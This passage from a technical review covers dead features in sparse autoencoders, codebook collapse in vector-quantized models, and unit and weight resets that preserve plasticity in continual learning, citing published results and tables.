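In April 2024, Anthropic published a training recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. It used different starting weights and introduced the sparsity penalty gradually, and fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. Adding resampling or ghost gradients did not lower the loss further. Anthropic thought resampling might still help if it targeted "low value" features instead of dead ones.

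Dead features remained a problem in the largest SAEs. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million features were alive in a 34-million-feature SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024.

The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a small penalty on every feature that is inactive on the current input, so that inactive features always receive a gradient. It has no separate step for finding dead features. The penalty's coefficient has to be tiny (0.000003) because the penalty applies so often. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand is penalized on the other 999. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful for reducing dead features.

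The same recipe sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each input at the start. With 131,072 features, each would initially respond to about 7.6% of inputs on average, far more than it should once training has made it more selective. Anthropic considers this initialization important for avoiding dead features, but it did not test every choice in the recipe separately.

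*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses resampling, for TopK SAEs in which each decoder vector has only a few nonzero entries. Every 1,000 steps, the method resets features that were active on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 samples. The new decoder vector comes from the residual, so it doesn't repeat what the live features explain. If more than 80% of features are dead, the method stops resampling.

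This test is much stricter than the original one. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would average 2.6 activations per window, so it would usually lose its weights. Interpretable features clustered around that frequency in an SAE trained by Bricken and colleagues, and the rule would have repeatedly erased many of them. The risk is much lower in Mendoza-Smith's main setup, where each token activates 64 of the 4,096 features, so the average feature is active on 1.6% of tokens.

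The choice of input looks riskier. Each dead feature copies the sample with the largest residual in the current batch. If the code follows this description literally, all the features it resets at the same step copy the same sample. In the new architecture they still differ, because each has its own random set of permitted entries. In the ordinary SAEs used for comparison, they would start as exact copies of each other.

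### Codebook resets

Vector-quantized models have a simpler form of the same problem. They replace each vector $\phi$ from an encoder with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook, and pass that entry on to the decoder:

$$c=\arg\min_j \lVert \phi-E_j\rVert_2^2$$

The model then only has to store the index $c$. Training moves an entry $E_j$ only when it is the nearest entry to some vector, so an entry that is never the nearest stays where it is, like a k-means center with no data points. Having many unused entries is called codebook collapse.

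Replacing inactive entries is older than SAE resampling. SoundStream, an audio compression model from 2021, already did so periodically, as Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) note in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*

Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026), in *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, give a typical version of the rule. Their system stores documents for a language model as codebook indices. For each entry, it keeps a running average $u_j$ of the number of times $n_j$ that the current batch selected it:

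$$u_j\leftarrow \gamma\,u_j+(1-\gamma)\,n_j$$

When $u_j$ falls below a threshold $\epsilon$, the program replaces the entry with a random encoder output from the current batch. It uses each output at most once, which avoids the duplicates that SAE resampling allows. It also sets $u_j$ to the average across the codebook, so that the new entry isn't replaced again before vectors have had time to select it. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold at 1% of the average, a new entry that no vector selects would last about 458 batches.

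The running averages all start at zero, so most entries are likely to fall below the threshold on the first batch. The reset rule then also initializes the codebook from data.

Codebook resets are less disruptive than SAE resampling. Moving an entry that no vector uses cannot increase the distance from any vector to its nearest entry. This guarantee fails if the reset threshold also includes entries with a little use, because the vectors assigned to them must then switch to their next-nearest entry. An SAE adds the outputs of its features together, so a new feature changes the reconstruction of every input that activates it.

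Reyhanian and Wiskott tested resetting codebook entries on ImageNet. When too few vectors were matched to an entry over the last ten batches, they replaced it with an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5, and 2 worked best.

A window of ten batches is reasonable here, though it would be far too short for an SAE. Each image produces a 64 × 64 grid of vectors, or 4,096 selections. Even with one image per batch, ten batches contain 40,960 selections, an average of 40 for each entry in a codebook of 1,024. An entry this far below average is mostly wasted capacity, whereas an SAE feature may be rare because it represents something rare.

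Resets improved reconstruction in both a single-codebook model and a hierarchical model with two codebooks. Shrinking the entries from 64 numbers to 16, while adding entries to keep the total size constant, improved reconstruction further in both models. Each change also raised perplexity, which measures how many entries the model effectively uses. A codebook with four entries has a perplexity of 4 if the model uses them equally. If one entry takes 97% of the selections and the others 1% each, the perplexity is only about 1.2, even though no entry is dead.

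With these measures in place, increasing the single codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 entries raised the average signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed images from 34.1 to 35.3 decibels, a reduction of roughly a quarter in squared error. The hierarchical model improved from 34.5 to 35.8 decibels with the same total number of entries. It outperformed the single-codebook model by 0.3 to 0.5 decibels in every setting. Reyhanian and Wiskott conclude that much of the advantage usually credited to hierarchy comes from better use of the codebook.

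Some newer designs avoid the problem by not learning a codebook. Finite scalar quantization rounds each coordinate to one of a few fixed levels, so there are no entries to reset.

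## Why features die, and when a better starting point makes resampling unnecessary

Resampling and AuxK are meant to revive features that have already died. But in some SAEs, most features are dead before the first training step, and better starting values would have kept them alive. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture and settings on activations from several models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Since the SAE setup was the same each time, the cause had to lie in the activations.

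### A constant shift and a varying signal

In the layers with many dead features, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across tokens. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's encoder weight on the large entry is 0.01, that entry adds about 10 to the feature's score (its value before the activation function). The other entries together change the score by only about 1, because the encoder vector has length one, so the feature is active on every input. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the feature is never active.

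In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and all biases start at zero, a feature's score splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x=\underbrace{w\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on what the input contains. Unit D in the four-unit network was dead for a similar reason. Its weights point away from the mean of its inputs.

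Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of each entry's standard deviation. This ratio alone determines the share of dead features at the start of training. Encoder vectors start as random directions in $d$ dimensions, and the projection of a random direction onto a fixed vector is roughly normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. Shifts therefore vary between features with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, and a feature's signal typically varies between inputs with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.

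A ReLU feature is dead if no input's signal is large enough to overcome its negative shift. Out of 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, about one lies more than $C=4.26$ standard deviations above the mean. A feature therefore dies if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of features with such a shift is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

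The dimension $d$ cancels out. With TopK, a feature's score must also be among the $k$ largest of $n$ at least once. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts dominate and the same features rank highest on almost every input. The score needed is then roughly the value that only a fraction $k/n$ of the shifts exceed, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

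For $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes features that ReLU alone would kill. The approximation is tight only for $\gamma$ above about 3, so the 3% figure is rough.

Simon and colleagues checked the formulas on 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, with no fitted parameters. The ReLU formula overestimates death in some layers because real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations above the mean, enough to activate features that the formula predicts are dead.

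Calculating $\gamma$ also requires tokens of similar length. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, token lengths vary so much that the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death was −0.61 without normalization.

### Fast and slow revival

A dead feature's own weights get no gradient, but the feature can still revive if other parts of the SAE change. On artificial data with $\gamma=20$, Simon and colleagues found that how quickly a feature revives depends on how it died.

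Features that had positive scores but never ranked in the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. At first, the features most aligned with the mean are active on every input, and they quickly learn to reconstruct the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the score that other features need to reach the top $k$.

Features with permanently negative scores took much longer to revive, and some were still dead after two million steps. Their revival depends on the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the SAE subtracts from every input before encoding it. As this bias approaches $\mu$, the shifts disappear. In the example above, the feature with a shift of −10 could become active once the bias reached about 57% of the mean, which would reduce the shift to −4.26.

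An experiment with a frozen bias confirmed the difference. Features with positive scores revived almost as before, while those with negative scores stayed dead.

The bias learns slowly partly because its effect on a score doesn't grow with the input. If an entry is always 1,000, changing its encoder weight by 0.001 changes the score by 1, while changing the corresponding bias by 0.001 has only the effect of changing the input by 0.001. The live features therefore learn the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias toward the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze all the features and trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

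This also explains why two layers with the same $\gamma$ can recover at different speeds. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead. But the mean vector was 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of its features were still dead, compared with 83% in ESM3.

AuxK helps by preventing new deaths. It doesn't make the bias learn faster, and it gives no gradient to features with negative scores. When the activations of the top-ranked features shrink, the scores of some other features fall below zero. At $\gamma=20$, these new deaths cancelled about half of the fast revivals. AuxK prevented nearly all of them by giving a gradient to inactive features with positive scores. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it helped little because most of the features with negative scores had been dead from the start.

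Resampling would also work poorly on uncentered data. At $\gamma=15$, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 because both consist mostly of the mean, so features copied from them would start as near duplicates.

### Centering the activations

The simplest remedy is to set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the mean activation before training, which removes the shift from every feature. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, around 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training. AuxK reduced the dead share to about 25%, and centering kept it near zero throughout training.

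Centering also improved the surviving features. On artificial data with $\gamma=40$, Simon and colleagues compared each true feature with the most similar learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.38 without centering and 0.97 with it. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features had at least one matching feature for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered SAE with 8,192 features had a match for 73.

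The ordinary mean can be a bad center if a few tokens have extreme activations. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead at the start without centering, and 92% were dead with centering on the ordinary mean. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, left no features dead at the start. Simon and colleagues therefore use it by default, calculating it from just 500 tokens.

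Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Gao and colleagues (2024) already used centering, but neither explained when it matters. It makes little difference on GPT-2, where $\gamma$ is low.

### When a few directions hold most of the variation

In Evo1, a genomic model, centering still left 73% of features dead at the start of training and about 58% dead at the end. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components (independent directions of variation in its activations) account for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with these four directions get the largest scores on almost every input, so the others never reach the top $k$.

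Whitening fixes this by rescaling the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. It eliminated initial death in every model Simon and colleagues tested. But it changes what the SAE learns, because errors in a direction that barely varied before now count as much as errors in the direction that varied most. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening only when the effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

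*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) reports a milder version of the problem in language models. Attention layer outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for other activations. In a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features.

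Active Subspace Initialization aims to prevent dead features by changing the starting weights rather than the data. It projects the random decoder vectors onto the directions in which the data varies most, then copies the projected vectors into the encoder. Combined with a different optimizer, SparseAdam, it cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features.

SparseAdam updates a feature's running averages only when the feature has a gradient. Under ordinary Adam, a feature that activates after a long inactive period gets an oversized first update, as unit D did after its reset, and momentum then keeps moving its weights without any new gradient. A single activation can move a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, which could easily make a rarely active feature inactive again.

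Without SparseAdam, Active Subspace Initialization left more dead features than AuxK at the largest sizes but still gave better reconstructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the features revived by AuxK contribute little. They caution that they have shown a correlation between low rank and death but have not established the mechanism. The initialization doesn't help for Evo1 at sensible settings, because a few of the selected directions still dominate the rest.

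### Anthropic's starting values

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which ended training with fewer than 1% of features dead, initializes each feature's encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. Each feature then adds to the reconstruction the same direction it detects in the input, so its first updates are more likely to be useful. With more features, however, the initial reconstruction error rises, presumably because too many features respond to each input.

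The recipe also starts all biases at zero, which leaves any shift from the mean in place. Its success probably depended on the low $\gamma$ of the language models Anthropic was studying. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe deals with both problems. It scales the encoder vectors down as the number of features grows, and uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that the feature is active on a target fraction of inputs. For a plain ReLU feature with a shift of −10 and a signal with standard deviation 1, a target of 7.6% requires a bias of about 8.6. This bias cancels most of the shift, so the feature initially responds to the varying part of the input. Features in directions with little variance also start active, because they don't have to outrank the others.

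### Feature starvation

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) offer another explanation, based on correlated features. Under an L1 penalty, each input has an ideal sparse code, the one with the lowest total loss. If two decoder vectors are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the input can switch the ideal code from one to the other. A single-layer encoder cannot reproduce such abrupt switches. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the unstable features' scores below zero, where the features get no gradient.

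Their alternative adds a penalty on squared activations and gives each feature its own L1 weight $w_i$:

$$L=\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i z_i+\lambda_2\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

The squared penalty limits how fast the ideal code can change. With fixed weights, moving the input by a distance $\delta$ provably changes the code by at most $\delta/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda_2=0.0001$, so the limit is about $35\,\delta$, which is loose for inputs that all have length one.

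The table compares the method with TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Data | Active features | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, highly correlated | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
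| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On the language models, the new method gave worse reconstructions even when it kept many more features alive. The TopK SAEs were also trained without AuxK, which made them weaker than the ones normally used.

The new method has its clearest advantage on the artificial data, but this data may not isolate the effect of correlation. Every true feature contains a large shared component. If the 16 active features all had equal positive strength, this component would give the data a $\gamma$ of about 12. By the TopK formula, that alone would make about 96% of the features in a 1,024-feature SAE dead at the start. Repeating the experiment with centered data would show how much of the feature death comes from correlation.

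It is also unclear why the method works. Chaudhry and colleagues say it penalizes highly active features more strongly, which leaves room for others. But their formula for $w_i$ gives the most active features the smallest L1 penalties. The squared penalty, which rises steeply with activation, seems a more likely reason.

### Encoder drift in codebooks

A good starting point for an SAE stays relevant because the model under study is fixed, so its activations don't change. But a vector-quantized model usually trains its encoder and codebook together, so the vectors the codebook has to match keep changing. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) identifies this encoder drift as the fundamental cause of dead codebook entries.

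For example, suppose two entries sit at 0 and 1, each with a group of encoder outputs at its own position. A training step on inputs of the second group shifts all the outputs by 0.6 but moves only the second entry, to 1.1. The first group's outputs are now at 0.6, which is closer to 1.1 than to 0. The first entry loses all its outputs and stops receiving updates. Larger batches should help because they update more entries at each step, and in the experiments they improved reconstruction.

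In *NSVQ*, a follow-up by the same group, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better starting point would solve the problem. They trained an ordinary autoencoder to convergence and placed the codebook entries by k-means clustering of its outputs. This codebook would already have been close to a stable solution if the encoder had been frozen. But when they resumed training and let the encoder change, the share of entries in use still fell.

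Their method therefore protects the codebook throughout the drift. Each encoder output moves nearby entries toward itself, not only the one it selects, and the method replaces entries that stay inactive. When the average distance between outputs and their selected entries has not reached a new low for ten epochs (passes through the data), the method freezes the encoder. The codebook and decoder then adapt to fixed outputs before the final stage of training.

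They tested the parts on ImageNet with 65,536 entries and measured rFID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and original images. A lower rFID means better reconstructions.

| Method | Entries in use | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Pull on nearby entries | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| Pull and replacement | 100% | 2.24 |
| Pull, replacement and freezing | 100% | 2.10 |

Replacement improved reconstruction even though nearly all entries were already in use. Freezing helped only when a period of adaptation came between the freeze and the final stage. When the final stage began immediately, rFID was 2.59, worse than with no freezing.

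### A bad start or a stuck search

To tell whether the starting values are causing dead features, one can run an untrained SAE on about 100,000 inputs and count the dead ones. If many are dead, more random draws are a poor remedy. For example, at $\gamma=15$, a random TopK feature has about a 2% chance of being alive at the start. Centering usually raises this chance to nearly 100%, which is like raising $p$ in the ten-component example instead of drawing more often.

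Features that start alive and die later suggest a problem in the optimization. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE that began with no dead features, but a strong L1 penalty still killed about 80% of them. Too high a learning rate can also kill features. Gao and colleagues used centering too, so the mean is probably not why so many of their features died without countermeasures. When features die during training, a lower penalty or learning rate may be enough. Resampling or AuxK is also more likely to help in this case, because a replacement feature has a chance of staying alive.

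Limited data may also keep some features silent. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the 39% of features that remain silent on Llama, because about 400 million training tokens may contain too few examples for very specialized features. Resetting those features could erase something useful, whereas more data might activate them.

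## Resetting low-utility units and weights during continual learning

Sparse autoencoders usually have one fixed task, but many other networks have to learn a long series of tasks, and they often get worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, where a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

Partial resets are a common remedy, because replacing the least useful units or weights gives the network fresh capacity.

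### How networks lose plasticity

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learns to tell apart a different pair of classes, such as cats and houses. It trains on 1,200 images for 250 epochs and then classifies 200 new ones. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy means that the network is getting worse at learning. In an earlier version of the work, Dohare and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a linear network, one with no hidden layers.

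A second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. Adding classes makes the task harder, so the baseline was a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy up to 40 classes, but by 100 classes the continuously trained network was 5% less accurate than the retrained one.

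The third test needed little enough computation to be studied more closely. Each of its 800 tasks shuffled the pixels of the MNIST handwritten digits into a new fixed order. As accuracy fell, more units died, up to 25% of them at one learning rate. Dead units in the first layer stayed dead, like unit D in the four-unit network. The weights also grew, and the effective rank of the hidden layers fell, which means that many units had become redundant. With Adam, the results were much worse, and about 60% of units died. Dead units, weight size and effective rank don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, though. Dropout, which silences random units during training, increased the loss but left all three about the same.

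Reinforcement learning agents can lose plasticity even when their environment stays constant, because their training data changes with their behavior. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Experiments of this kind usually stop at 3 million steps, which would hide the problem.

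Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the main cause of dormant units. In an image classifier, the share of dormant units fell during training when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled. Atari agents still accumulated dormant units when trained on a fixed dataset, but not when their targets were fixed as well. In the MNIST test, however, only the inputs change and the labels stay the same, so changing inputs can also produce dead units.

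### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds occasional resets to ordinary training. Each unit $i$ has a running utility:

$$u_i\leftarrow \eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit has high utility if it has recently sent large signals to the next layer.

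After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. Update the utilities and add one to each unit's age.
2. Count the units older than the maturity threshold $m$, multiply by the replacement rate $\rho$, and add the result to a counter.
3. When the counter passes 1, choose the mature unit with the lowest utility. Draw new incoming weights for it from the original random distribution, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.
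4. Subtract 1 from the counter.

The counter allows very slow replacement. In the CIFAR-100 test, the last layer had 512 units and $\rho$ was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced one unit about every 200 updates.

In the four-unit network, the contributions $|h_i|\,|w_i|$ on the example input are 0.6 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D. If C's running utility was 0.08, it becomes $0.99\times0.08+0.01\times0.1=0.0802$, while D's stays at zero. If the counter now passes 1, the algorithm resets D, and the network's output remains 0.35.

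With $\rho=0.0001$, the next replacement comes about 2,500 updates later. By then D may have become more useful than C, leaving C with the lowest utility. The algorithm would then reset C even though it is working, because the replacement rate doesn't depend on whether any unit is useless. If C still contributes 0.1 on this input, the output drops by 0.1, because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero.

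The earlier version of the algorithm partly compensates for removing a unit by adding the unit's average contribution to the biases of the next layer. This preserves the unit's average effect but not how its effect varied with the input. If C's output averages 0.15 and its outgoing weight is 0.5, the correction is 0.075. The network's output then drops by only 0.025 on the example input, but it rises by 0.075 on inputs where C's output was zero.

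That version also had a more elaborate utility score. It used the difference between a unit's output and its average output, so a unit that always outputs 5 would score zero, since a bias could replace it. It then divided by the total size of the incoming weights, because units with small incoming weights can change their function faster. Every part of this score helped in an ablation, but the 2024 version uses the simpler formula.

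The maturity threshold in the ImageNet test was 100 updates, which may be too low. A running average that starts at zero with $\eta=0.99$ reaches only 63% of its true level after 100 updates, so it underestimates the utility of newly mature units. The CIFAR-100 test used a threshold of 1,000, which avoids this problem.

In the ImageNet test, continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th task than on the first. On CIFAR-100, it did not fall behind a network retrained from scratch, and it finished with 76.13% accuracy and almost no dead units. It also kept the walking robot improving, although it needed some weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step) to make the results less sensitive to the settings.

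Some methods preserve plasticity without resets. Weight decay alone kept accuracy from falling over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, as did shrink-and-perturb, which combines weight decay with noise added to every weight. Continual backpropagation was the most accurate of the three.

Because the replacement rate is fixed, the algorithm keeps resetting units even when nothing has changed. Su, Dai and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits*, instead adjust the rate according to how far a recommendation system's predictions are from users' behavior. On six datasets, this reduced cumulative regret, the reward lost by not recommending the best item, by up to 12.82%.

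The utility score also reflects only about the last 100 updates. If a unit was essential for an earlier task but is unused in the current one, its score soon falls and the algorithm may reset it. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address forgetting. Applying the same score to a sparse autoencoder would risk resetting features that are active on only one token in a million.

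*CBPNet* (Shao, Diao and colleagues, 2025) protects old knowledge by freezing a pretrained image model and using continual backpropagation only in a small block added after it. The trainable parts are less than 0.2% of the size of the frozen model. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 85.30% without the block to 86.31% with it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the resets, because the block also adds weights. Training the same block without resets would show how much of the gain comes from the extra weights.

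### Scoring by activation or gradient

ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, compares a unit's average activation with the average for its layer of $H$ units:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

At regular intervals, it resets every unit whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.1. It may therefore reset no units or hundreds at once, whereas continual backpropagation replaces units at a steady rate.

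*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) compares ReDo with ReGraMa, a 2025 method that scores units by the size of their gradients. The table shows how the scores would rank the four example units on a single input. The last column uses the gradient of a unit's incoming weights, divided by the layer average.

| Unit | Contribution (continual backpropagation) | Relative activation (ReDo) | Relative gradient |
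|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.35 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| D, dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, just after a reset | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

All three scores identify the dead unit, but they rate the others differently. ReDo ranks B above A because it ignores outgoing weights. The gradient score rates B and C equally because it depends on the outgoing weight and the error but not on how strongly the unit is active.

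The utility measures also give different scores to a unit that has just been reset. Its contribution and gradient scores are zero, but it is usually active straight away, so a maturity threshold is less necessary in ReDo.

A gradient score could also be low for a useful unit. When a network fits its data well, a unit that has converged to a good solution may receive only small gradients, so on a fixed dataset the score could favor resetting converged units. This is less of a problem in reinforcement learning, where the targets keep changing.

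ReDo's main results concern the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step. Raising this ratio from the default of 0.25 to 1 or 2 in DQN, a standard Atari agent, produced more dormant units and much lower scores, even though more updates should help an agent learn more from the same experience. With ReDo, the agent avoided this collapse and benefited from the additional updates. These results cover 17 games with five runs each. A threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0, so it helped to reset some units that were still slightly active.

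Dohare and colleagues, who developed continual backpropagation, ran a preliminary test of ReDo on one task, the walking robot, with 15 combinations of settings. ReDo with weight decay did much better than ordinary PPO, but its performance still declined over time and was worse than that of PPO with weight decay alone.

Any activation-based score also depends on the activation function. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, used tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. A tanh unit stuck near 1 sends a large signal but barely responds to its input, so the usual utility would protect it from being reset. They therefore replaced $|h|$ with $1-h^2$, which is high when the unit can still change. This factor has the opposite weakness because it is highest for a unit that always outputs zero.

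Another option is to judge each unit by its own history. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, track the time between a unit's activations and reset the unit when its firing rate has effectively dropped to zero. This would suit rarely active features better than a single waiting period for all units, since a long gap is stronger evidence that a unit has stopped firing if it usually fires often.

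### Resetting single weights

Resetting a whole unit discards all its incoming weights, including any useful ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) therefore developed selective weight reinitialization, which resets individual weights. In *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, they found that it maintains plasticity in a wider variety of settings than resetting units does.

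The method scores each weight by its size, $|w|$, or by $|w\,g|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. The second score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The method then resets the lowest-scoring weights, either a fixed proportion or all those below a threshold. It sets them to new random values or to the mean of the original distribution, which is normally zero.

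The choice of score matters a lot in the four-unit network. The smallest weight, 0.2, belongs to A, the most useful unit. Setting it to zero would lower the network's output from 0.35 to 0.15, further from the correct answer of 1. The dead unit D has larger weights (−0.6, −0.4 and −0.8), so their size doesn't show that it is dead. The gradient-based score identifies D because all its gradients are zero, and it gives A's small weight a score of 0.13.

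### Graded resets

McCutcheon and colleagues object that all of these methods make all-or-nothing changes. A unit just below the threshold loses all its weights, while one just above it keeps them. In reinforcement learning, a sudden change in the network also changes the agent's behavior and therefore the data it learns from next, so a small disturbance can grow into a collapse.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) offers a gentler alternative to resetting, a penalty that pulls every weight toward its own initial value. The task loss counteracts this pull on weights that matter for the current task, while unimportant ones drift back. Unlike weight decay, this penalty could reactivate unit D, provided D was active at initialization.

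Calibrated Partial Resets, the method of McCutcheon and colleagues, pulls units toward fresh random values by an amount that depends on their utility. The utility $u_i$ is a running average of the relative gradient, so its average in each layer is 1. Every 1,000 optimizer steps or so, each unit gets a reset fraction

$$r_i=\rho\,\min\!\big(2\,\sigma(-\kappa(u_i-1)),\,1\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

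where $\rho$ is now the largest fraction allowed. The incoming and outgoing weights become

$$w_{\text{in}}\leftarrow(1-r_i)\,w_{\text{in}}+r_i\,\xi,\qquad w_{\text{out}}\leftarrow(1-r_i)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh random initialization. With $\rho=0.015$, a reset of unit C lowers the network's output by only about 0.003, compared with 0.1 for a full reset.

The grading is fairly coarse. With the recommended $\kappa=16$, every unit with average or lower utility, including dead units, gets the full 1.5%. The fraction falls to 0.5% at 1.1 times the average utility and 0.1% at 1.2 times. The method therefore mainly protects above-average units and changes the others slowly.

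Many small resets also don't have the same effect as one full reset. Without gradient updates, 46 partial resets would shrink a unit's old weights by half. But if each reset draws new random values, most of these cancel out, and the incoming weights would end up only about 9% as large as those of a fresh unit. The method therefore works more like shrink-and-perturb applied to low-utility units than like a slow version of ReDo.

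In the main experiment, the simulated walking robot trained for 400 million steps, and the ground friction changed every 20 million. A second experiment used a humanoid robot. The table gives interquartile means over 15 runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Method | Robot with four legs, peak | Robot with four legs, final | Humanoid, peak | Humanoid, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
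| Adam, no resets | 8,034 | −1,921 | 3,366 | 1,737 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 7,812 | −341 | 4,268 | 3,477 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 | 2,439 | 2,021 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 | 4,967 | 4,001 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 2,581 | 2,487 |
| Calibrated Partial Resets | 8,380 | 7,494 | 6,264 | 4,611 |

On the four-legged robot, the full-reset methods ended with far higher performance than plain Adam but never matched Adam's peak. Resetting units kept the networks learning but reduced their performance somewhat. Calibrated Partial Resets avoided this trade-off.

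McCutcheon and colleagues define a collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak that lasts for at least 4 million steps. By this definition, only Calibrated Partial Resets never collapsed. With a threshold of 4,000, it still never collapsed, while Adam and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa also never collapsed, but only because their peaks were too low for such a large drop.

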